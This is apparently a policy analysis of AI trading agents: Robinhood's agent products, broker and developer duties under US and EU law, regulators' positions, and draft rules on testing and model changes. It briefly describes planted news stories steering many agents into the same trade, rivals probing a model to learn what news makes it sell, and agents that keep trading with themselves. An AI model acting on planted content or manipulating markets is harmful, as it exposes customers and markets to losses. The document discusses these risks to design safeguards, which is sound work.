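In September, Robinhood announced a second product, Robinhood Agents, which runs inside its own app. The customer picks a model from OpenAI or another AI company and types instructions, and Robinhood supplies the rest. Customers must approve each trade unless they turn that setting off. Robinhood was still introducing such approvals for outside agents when Finder wrote its guide.

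Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, an undated contract for employees testing an early version of its agent, describes the agent as a language model with tools, skills and memory. Robinhood operates everything except the model, and it logged all of the testers' interactions, partly to monitor compliance. Yet the contract states that "you, not Robinhood, direct and are responsible for the strategy".

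The testers' contract also warns that pausing the agent does not cancel orders Robinhood has already received, whereas an EU firm's kill function has to cancel such orders. Customers may have different terms, but anyone who relies on pausing the agent should check whether that cancels orders already received.

Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, the public page for the new product, repeats the disclaimer about third-party agents that Robinhood does not control or monitor. That disclaimer suits an agent the customer brings from elsewhere, but it is much less convincing for one that Robinhood assembled, connected to its own data and offered to customers in its app. If the model, instructions and tools together count as the algorithm, Robinhood supplied most of it.

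### The brokers' case

Roberts reports that Robinhood does not consider hosting an agent to be financial advice, and that it sees a customer who follows an agent's suggestion as much like one who asks the internet or a friend. Investors have long been free to trade on newsletters, spreadsheets and bad tips. A broker that takes orders from such customers doesn't have to check where their ideas came from, and it has no obvious way to inspect a model that runs on another company's servers.

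There is also a practical argument for letting outside agents connect to brokers. Robinhood presents its connection as a replacement for "workarounds or unofficial APIs". If brokers had to answer for every decision an outside agent made, most would probably ban them. Some customers would then give an agent their password and let it trade through the ordinary website, where it could reach all their savings and its orders would not be labelled. Giving the agent a separate account with a fixed balance is safer.

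The comparison with a friend who gives tips is weaker when the agent acts alone. A customer has to place the order after hearing a friend's tip and might reconsider first, whereas an agent can read a story and trade on it while the customer is asleep. The customer also can't test the agent properly, because few customers would know how to run 1,000 scenarios to find its failure rate, and doing so would make no sense for an agent with $1,250 to invest.

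The broker also benefits when customers trade more. Robinhood charges no commission on shares but receives payments for sending customers' orders to trading firms and exchanges, according to The Information. Those payments might be lower for agents' orders if agents react to news faster than people, because the trading firms would then earn less from those orders. With outside agents, the customer or the AI company, rather than the broker, pays to run the model. These incentives are a reason not to leave the whole question to a disclaimer, though they don't show that the brokers' legal argument is wrong.

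### What US brokers still have to do

US securities law voids any contract term that waives a firm's duty to comply with it, but a disclaimer can still help Robinhood in a dispute over a customer's losses.

The Market Access Rule gives a broker-dealer exclusive control of its order checks, except that it may assign some regulatory checks by contract to a customer that is also a broker-dealer. A retail investor or a chatbot can't take over any of the checks. The rule applies to the broker-dealer that gives the order access to a market, which may not be the investor's own broker. If Robinhood sends an order to a trading firm that passes it on to an exchange, the trading firm needs the checks. If the trading firm fills the order from its own holdings, the order never reaches an exchange and the rule may not apply.

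FINRA's Rule 3110 is harder to avoid because it covers a broker's whole business. An outside agent isn't on the broker's staff, so the broker need not supervise its reasoning as it would a junior trader's, but the broker must look for manipulation in the orders it receives. If a customer's agent keeps trading with itself, the broker can't ignore the alerts, even if the customer has accepted all the risk.

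The SEC's Regulation Best Interest requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend a trade or an investment strategy. It doesn't cover trades that customers choose for themselves. Whether something is a recommendation depends on the circumstances, including whether it would reasonably influence an investor to trade a particular security and how closely it is tailored to that investor. If an agent reads a customer's holdings and proposes selling 40 shares of a named company, the proposal seems to qualify easily as a recommendation.

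It is harder to determine whether the broker recommended the trade. If the customer uses an outside agent, the broker has a good argument that it did not, because the customer chose the model and the broker may never have seen the suggestion. A regulator would be more difficult to persuade if the agent were inside the broker's own app. The customer's approval of each trade doesn't settle whether the broker recommended it, because customers also approve trades that human brokers recommend.

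Robinhood's responsibility for a customer's portfolio depends heavily on how the service is legally classified. Its automated investing service manages portfolios for a percentage fee through a registered investment adviser, which owes its clients a fiduciary duty. The service had more than 285,000 customers by late April, according to The Information. If a customer instead asked an agent in the same app to build and rebalance a similar portfolio, Robinhood would treat the customer as the person making every decision.

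### Whether the developer must register

In the US, a company in the business of advising others about securities for pay generally needs to register as an investment adviser or qualify for an exemption. A company in the business of carrying out securities trades for others generally has to register as a broker, and taking a payment for each trade is an important sign that it is a broker.

A model company that charges by the token, whatever the customer uses the model for, can argue that it sells software. That argument is much weaker for a start-up that sells a share-picking agent and keeps 10% of the profits. A model company that advertises its general-purpose model for financial analysis and adds special tools for it falls between the two. The US Supreme Court decided in 1985 that publishers of impersonal investment newsletters need not register as advisers, but advice based on one customer's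 own portfolio is not impersonal.

In a letter of 23 June 2026 on agentic trading, eight House Democrats led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman asked the SEC where it draws these lines. They argue that AI firms have "operated largely outside the securities regulatory framework" while their systems make or enable important investment decisions (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading*, 2026).

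The letter contains 13 questions. Several go directly to the division of responsibility:

- whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes any of the broker's duties
- what liability developers have when their agents trade for retail investors
- when an agent or its developer would have to register
- whether the SEC gave any broker or developer formal approval or relief before launch

The signatories also asked whether the SEC requires safeguards such as funding limits and transaction logs, and whether Congress needs to change the law. They wanted answers by 31 July, but as members of the minority party they could not compel the SEC to reply.

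Whether developers must register as advisers is probably a more useful question than whether agents must, since software can't hold a licence or pay a fine. If the SEC treated every company whose model proposes a trade as an adviser, the large model companies might block such requests. If it treated none of them as advisers, a specialist could avoid an adviser's duties by describing its stock-picking service as a general assistant. How a company earns its money and advertises its product seems a better test than whether the product contains a language model.

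### Direct electronic access in the EU

EU law is clearest on direct electronic access, where a professional client sends orders to an exchange under another firm's trading code. Only investment firms and banks may provide this access. Suppose a fund manager that is not an investment firm runs the example agent and sends its orders through a bank. ESMA considers the bank solely responsible for the manager's compliance with the algorithmic trading rules. If the client were an investment firm, it would be responsible too, but the bank would remain responsible.

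The bank must run its own order checks and real-time monitoring, separate from the fund manager's. It may buy the checks from a vendor or use those a venue offers, but only the bank may set or change the limits. If the fund manager lets the agent place orders of up to €500,000 and the bank sets a limit of €300,000 based on the fund manager's credit, the agent can't send an order for €400,000, even with the fund manager's approval.

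RTS 6 also requires the bank to examine the client, including its strategies, systems and past trading, before giving it access. Because a new agent has no past trading, the bank would have to rely on the client's test records, and the client knows only what the model company has told it about the model. But the bank can refuse access until it has seen enough evidence, which gives the client a strong reason to test the agent well.

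A retail customer's agent probably falls outside these rules. Under Delegated Regulation 2017/565, a person has direct electronic access only if they control the exact fraction of a second at which an order enters the market. The regulation's preamble distinguishes such access from orders that a trading venue's members pass on electronically, such as those placed through online brokerage. An agent connected to Robinhood sends its order to the broker, which decides how and when to pass it on. If an EU broker offered the same service, it would not have to examine each customer's agent as the bank examines its client.

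Another statement in ESMA's briefing might still bring the broker within RTS 6. ESMA considers a firm to be engaging in algorithmic trading if it executes an order initiated by an algorithm that "another market participant" operates. A private investor is a market participant in the ordinary sense, so the statement could cover an order from a retail agent.

There are good reasons to doubt that ESMA intended the broad reading. Its example is one firm that generates orders and another that executes them. On the broad reading, an online broker would become an algorithmic trader as soon as one customer connected an agent, and might not know it if the agent used the ordinary website. The broker would then have to ensure proper testing of software it has never seen, which could change whenever the customer typed a new instruction. The briefing isn't binding, and ESMA's older answer that merely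 passing on an order is not algorithmic trading also supports a narrower reading, at least for brokers that leave execution to another firm.

Many brokers that execute orders themselves use software to split or time them, so RTS 6 already applies to that part of their business. These firms would be sensible to apply their normal order controls to everything that arrives through an agent connection, without claiming to have tested the agents.

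### Who certifies what

The table sets out the result for four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who must test the agent | Who must control its orders | What anyone certifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| An EU firm trades with its own agent on a rented model | The firm | The firm | As a venue member, the firm certifies its tests |
| A fund manager's agent uses an EU bank's direct electronic access | The manager or the bank, with the bank responsible | The bank | Unclear: members certify algorithms that they deploy, and the client deployed this one |
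| A retail customer's agent trades through a US broker | Nobody, by name | The broker-dealer that gives the order access to a market | That firm's chief executive certifies its order checks each year |
| A retail customer's agent trades through an EU broker | Probably nobody | The executing firm, if it trades by algorithm | Probably nothing about the agent |

Neither the model company nor the retail customer certifies anything in any of these arrangements. The customer can design a trading strategy in one sentence without taking the exam that FINRA requires of people who do the same job at a broker. If the broker builds the agent, its own staff write the standing instructions and tools, and some of them arguably need to register as designers. Robinhood could reply that the customer supplies the strategy. That argument is convincing for an instruction like "buy $200 of Ford", but less so for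 one like "make me some money".

Leaving retail agents untested is easier to defend when each one is small, because an agent with $1,250 can't disturb the market for a large company's shares, however badly it behaves. But the 200,000 customers use a handful of models, and many of their agents may read the same news. If a planted story persuaded a fifth of the agents to put all their money into one small company, they would buy about $50 million of its shares in 40,000 orders. Each order would be within its account's balance, and each customer would see only one surprising notification.

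The broker could see all 40,000. It can label orders that come through its agent connection, watch for a sudden rush into one share, and hold further agent purchases until an employee has read the story behind them. It could do this without examining anyone's model or giving up its position that customers direct their own accounts.

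## Choosing what to change in the rules

The example firm takes some precautions that no trading rule specifically requires, such as calculating how many bad decisions its tests can't rule out and checking every morning whether its supplier has changed the model. A rule-maker has to decide whether to make every firm do the same. It could keep the present technology-neutral rules, issue guidance, amend the rules on testing and changes, certify agents or models centrally, or place duties on the companies that develop the models.

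### What the authorities have said

ESMA has chosen guidance, in the form of its non-binding briefing of February 2026.

In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, SEC Chairman Paul Atkins argued in May 2026 against treating AI as needing an entirely new regime. He said that firms remain responsible for the tools they use and that the SEC "will not dictate which models firms must use". He also acknowledged that opaque models make decisions harder to understand and that errors could spread quickly if many firms used the same tools.

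Atkins's preferred precedent is the SEC's treatment of electronic trading systems in the 1990s. For several years, SEC staff dealt with new systems one at a time through no-action letters, in which they agreed not to recommend enforcement. The SEC then wrote a general rule, Regulation ATS. This approach let the SEC gain experience before committing to a general rule, but it depends on firms coming forward with their plans. In the same speech, Atkins proposed several possible rules for blockchain markets but none for AI agents.

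The CFTC seems more willing to write rules. In March, its chairman, Michael Selig, set out an agenda of principles-based regulation and closer alignment with the SEC (Giancarlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026, *CFTC Chairman Michael Selig Unveils the Agency's Comprehensive Regulatory Agenda*). But he has also indicated that the agency may write new rules on AI governance as firms begin to use AI for trading and advice (WatersTechnology, *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*).

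On 28 October, the CFTC held a public forum on AI and agentic finance. According to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*, Chair Selig promised a "grounded" approach that also took account of the risks, and asked the industry for its views. He said the current framework assumes regulators can identify each market participant and its role, which is harder when agents hold assets and trade for their users. EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reports that he also asked whether developers should register, and warned that agents built on similar models might trade alike.

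In the UK, the FCA commissioned a review of AI from Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, and published it in July 2026. *The Mills Review* finds that traditional "point-in-time validation" does not always work well for models that drift or behave unexpectedly. It recommends more continuous monitoring and a larger role for the FCA's AI Lab in evaluating models. The review does not call for AI-specific regulation, according to Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026). JD Supra's *FCA Studying Impact of AI On Financial Services* notes that wholesale markets were outside the review's scope, so its recommendations don't directly cover the example agent.

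The FCA also runs AI Live Testing, a programme in which firms try out AI systems in real use with the regulator's support. The first group, announced in December 2025, included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. A trading firm could learn a lot from taking part, but participation does not amount to approval.

The FCA is moving rules that the UK inherited from the EU into its own handbook. The FCA's *Supporting equity market transparency and considering market structure developments* (2026) proposes to put the UK version of RTS 7, which covers trading venues, into a new chapter, MAR 16, and revoke the original. The FCA aims to publish final rules in the first half of 2027. The proposals would not move or revoke RTS 6, which covers firms, according to the summary in A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* (2026), so the firms' rules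 could remain in a separate technical standard. The FCA needs the Treasury's approval to amend a technical standard but generally not to amend its handbook, so moving RTS 7 would make it easier for the FCA to change what venues ask their members to certify.

### The five options compared

| Option | How it would work | Who favours it | Main cost | Failure it could prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technology-neutral rules | Supervisors apply existing duties to any software | Atkins; largely the Mills Review | Each firm must work out what the duties mean for an agent | A detailed rule that soon becomes obsolete |
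| Issue guidance | The authority publishes what it expects | ESMA and FINRA | Careless firms can ignore it | An honest mistake, such as thinking that a trader's click takes an agent out of scope |
| Amend the testing and change rules | Firms must measure failure rates and control model changes | Selig is open to new AI rules but has not published any | Staff time, especially at small firms | A release based on a few successful runs |
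| Certify agents or models centrally | A public body tests them before use | Some academics | Delay, and a large staff of examiners | A firm that misjudges or hides poor results |
| Place duties on developers | Developers must keep versions stable and give notice of changes | The Mills Review, in part | New legislation; developers may ban trading | One faulty update that affects many firms |

Detailed rules go out of date quickly. A rule-maker in 2024 might reasonably have required trading firms to set their model's temperature to zero, a setting some suppliers no longer allow.

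Technical details fit better in guidance, which an authority can revise within months. But guidance can't force a firm to do expensive tests that its competitors skip. The most useful changes to the binding rules are therefore probably a few narrow duties that any firm can meet, whatever model it uses.

### Two proposals that US regulators withdrew

The CFTC's Regulation Automated Trading, proposed in 2015, would have required many automated traders to keep their source code in a repository that the CFTC and the Justice Department could inspect on request, without a subpoena. Trading firms objected strongly, because their code was among their most valuable secrets and a leak from a government computer could have ruined them. In 2016, the CFTC offered to require either a subpoena or the commissioners' approval before its staff could see the code, but Giancarlo, then a commissioner, still opposed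 the rule.

In 2020, the CFTC withdrew the whole proposal, including its less controversial requirements for testing and monitoring. The risk principles that replaced it require exchanges to prevent, detect and limit disruptions caused by electronic trading. Each exchange decides what its members must do, so the principles don't specify how a firm should test an agent.

Access to source code would be even less useful for the example agent. The firm's own code mostly assembles text and passes on orders, and the firm doesn't have a copy of the model. An inspector would learn more from the instructions, test results and saved sessions. Article 17 of MiFID II already lets supervisors ask firms for a description of their strategies, their limits and details of their tests. A rule-maker who wants better evidence can specify what those test details must include, which would avoid another dispute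 over code.

The SEC's 2023 proposal on predictive data analytics, which it withdrew in June 2025, failed partly because it covered too much. The proposal addressed conflicts of interest in the technology that brokers and advisers use to deal with investors. For example, a broker's app might encourage customers to trade more because the broker earns more when they do. Firms would have had to eliminate or neutralise any conflict that put their interests ahead of the customer's. But the proposal defined the technology to include almost any method that predicts or guides investors' behaviour, and the SEC's own examples included basic financial models in spreadsheets.

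That rule would not have covered the example agent, which trades the firm's own money. It might have covered an agent that a retail broker offers in its app, where the broker's interests do conflict with the customer's. The rule would have been easier to defend if the SEC had limited it to tools that propose or place trades for a particular customer.

### Licences and supervised tests

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the legal scholar Andrew Tutt proposed an agency that could keep certain algorithms off the market until trials had shown them to be safe and effective. Requiring this approval for trading algorithms would end the present system, in which firms judge their own tests. It would most affect firms that are overconfident or lack expertise. The EU's AI Act offers no easy route to such a requirement, because its yearly review can't readily add trading to the high-risk class.

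The usual objection to licensing each new model version is delay. If 100 firms each adopted three new versions a year and an examiner needed 75 hours to review each one, the regulator would need about 13 full-time examiners, which is affordable. But if each licence took three months, the example firm could not start trading on a new model until about 135 trading days after its release, and the supplier would have released three newer ones by then. If every edit to an agent's instructions also needed a licence, firms would stop correcting small mistakes.

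Supporters could reply that only the largest agents need a licence. An agent limited to €10 million of large European shares can't harm the market much, but one with €5 billion might. This seems reasonable, although a threshold based on each agent's size would miss many small agents that all make the same trade.

Licensing the model instead of the agent would be quicker, since there are far fewer models. But a model's behaviour depends heavily on how a firm uses it. For example, a one-sentence reminder stopped most of Claude Sonnet 5.5's self-trading. A licence for the model would therefore be weak evidence of how any particular agent behaves, and some customers would treat it as proof that their own agent was safe.

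The case for supervised testing without a licence is stronger. *The Agentic Regulator* suggests independent audits of firms' systems and regulator-run software that looks for dangerous patterns across the market. A supervisor could also give the same 200 invented news events to agents from 50 firms and count how often they place the same order. No firm can run this test alone. The supervisor would have to keep the events secret and replace them regularly, or later models might learn them in training.

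The economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, suggests changing the markets themselves. He argues that AI agents may learn to predict people but remain unpredictable to them, and he recommends segmented markets that preserve "a human fallback". If agents failed together, investors would still have somewhere to trade. However, dividing a market leaves fewer buyers and sellers in each part. Agents would also be hard to keep out of the human part, since a trader could type in whatever an agent suggested.

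### Identifying agents in order data

Supervisors can't currently see when many firms trade on the same model. Each firm chooses its own codes for the algorithms in its transaction reports, so if 50 agents running on one model all sold the same share, the reports would contain 50 unrelated codes.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving AI systems identifiers so that an investigator could find out which system caused an incident and whom to contact. The Mills Review considers a similar "Agent ID" for retail finance, which would show whom an agent acts for and with what authority. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the UK has no definition of agent identity yet, and that the review raises concerns about incompatible private standards emerging.

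The main objection to putting model names in transaction reports is cost. The FCA is trying to simplify these reports, and trading firms want it to continue. FIA (2026), a trade association for the derivatives industry, welcomed the removal of low-value fields and asked the FCA to avoid repeated changes to firms' systems and unnecessary differences from international standards.

A register would require less reporting than a new field. Each firm would tell its supervisor which model and version runs under each algorithm code, and update the entry when either changes. The example firm would file three updates a year instead of adding a model name to as many as 120,000 child orders. If the FCA prefers a new field, it should add one soon, because firms already have to rebuild their systems for the new reporting format. The FCA's *Improving the UK transaction reporting regime* scheduled a consultation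 on that format for October 2026.

Two firms can use the same model and trade quite differently, so a supervisor would use the register only to decide where to look, and would then check the trades to see whether the agents had acted alike. The register should stay confidential. If other traders knew which model was behind an order, they could test their own copy to find out what news would make it sell, and then plant that news.

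### A draft rule on test evidence

A rule-maker could add this article to RTS 6:

> This Article applies to a trading algorithm if the firm cannot reproduce its past orders from recorded inputs, or if the algorithm acts on text or other inputs whose possible range the firm cannot specify. Before deployment and after each material change, the firm shall record (a) what it counts as a failure, decided before testing; (b) how many different situations it tested and how many failures it found; (c) the highest failure rate consistent with those results at 95% confidence, and the number of failures a year that this rate implies; and (d) the loss that this number of failures could cause within the algorithm's limits, and the price movement assumed in calculating it. The person who authorises deployment shall state in writing why that loss is acceptable.

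The first sentence does not define AI. It excludes a conventional program that varies its timing at random, because the firm can replay the program's orders. It covers a language model that gives identical answers every time, because it could still misread an unfamiliar document. It also covers older programs that trade on words in headlines, which seems right, since they can misread the news too.

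The example firm could comply using the tests it has already planned. After 1,000 tests without a bad decision, the firm would record that its agent could still make up to 15 bad decisions a year. These could cost €150,000 if prices moved by 2% but €750,000 if they moved by 10%, so the draft requires the firm to disclose which price move it assumed.

The draft sets no maximum failure rate. If it required proof that an agent makes at most one bad decision a year, 15,000 events would have to be written. At 15 minutes each, that would take one employee more than two years.

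A small firm can make up for fewer tests by lowering its order limit. Suppose it runs a similar agent with orders a tenth of the size. If the agent gains 0.1% per order, it earns €125,000 a year. Writing 1,000 events takes 250 hours and, at €100 an hour, costs €25,000, or a fifth of that income. Writing only 200 costs €5,000, but the firm would then have to record up to 75 possible bad decisions a year. With a €50,000 limit on each order and a 2% price movement, those decisions could lose €75,000. Lowering the limit to €30,000 reduces the possible loss to €45,000 and still leaves room for the usual €25,000 order.

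A firm could still get a good result by writing easy events, so the supervisor should be able to read them and add some of its own. A trade association could write 1,000 events a year and split the cost among 50 small firms, at about €500 each.

### A draft rule on model changes

For firms that rent a model, a rule-maker could add:

> If a trading algorithm depends on another company's model, the firm's contract shall require the supplier to (a) keep each version unchanged and issue any correction as a new version; (b) give the firm at least enough notice to approve a replacement before withdrawing a version, unless an urgent safety problem makes this impossible; and (c) report any unplanned change immediately. A firm that cannot obtain these terms shall keep an approved alternative model or a tested plan for managing its positions without the model. Every firm shall check for changes on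 each trading day and suspend the algorithm if it finds one.

The 60 days' notice Anthropic promised in 2025 would not satisfy the draft, because the example firm needs about 110 calendar days to approve a replacement model. The firm would have to negotiate a longer notice period or use one of the alternatives. Keeping a second model approved would cost it about €22,500 a year in staff time, compared with €165,000 for a forced stop.

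The same stop would cost the small firm only €16,500, so it would do better to plan for a stop than to approve a second model. Without that choice, the rule would exclude most small firms, because a large model company has little reason to negotiate with a customer that spends a few thousand euros a year. The daily check is affordable, since running one event 100 times each morning would cost €2,500 a year (25,000 runs at ten cents each).

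Imposing these duties directly on the model company would be more efficient, since one promise would protect every customer. But an amendment to RTS 6 can't bind a developer that isn't an investment firm. The UK has a regime for overseeing critical technology suppliers, but its powers cover only systemic problems. The Mills Review recommends that the FCA consider asking the government to strengthen them. If legislators go further and make developers responsible for how their models trade, some developers may forbid trading in their terms of use. A duty limited to keeping versions stable and giving proper notice would leave them much less reason to do so.
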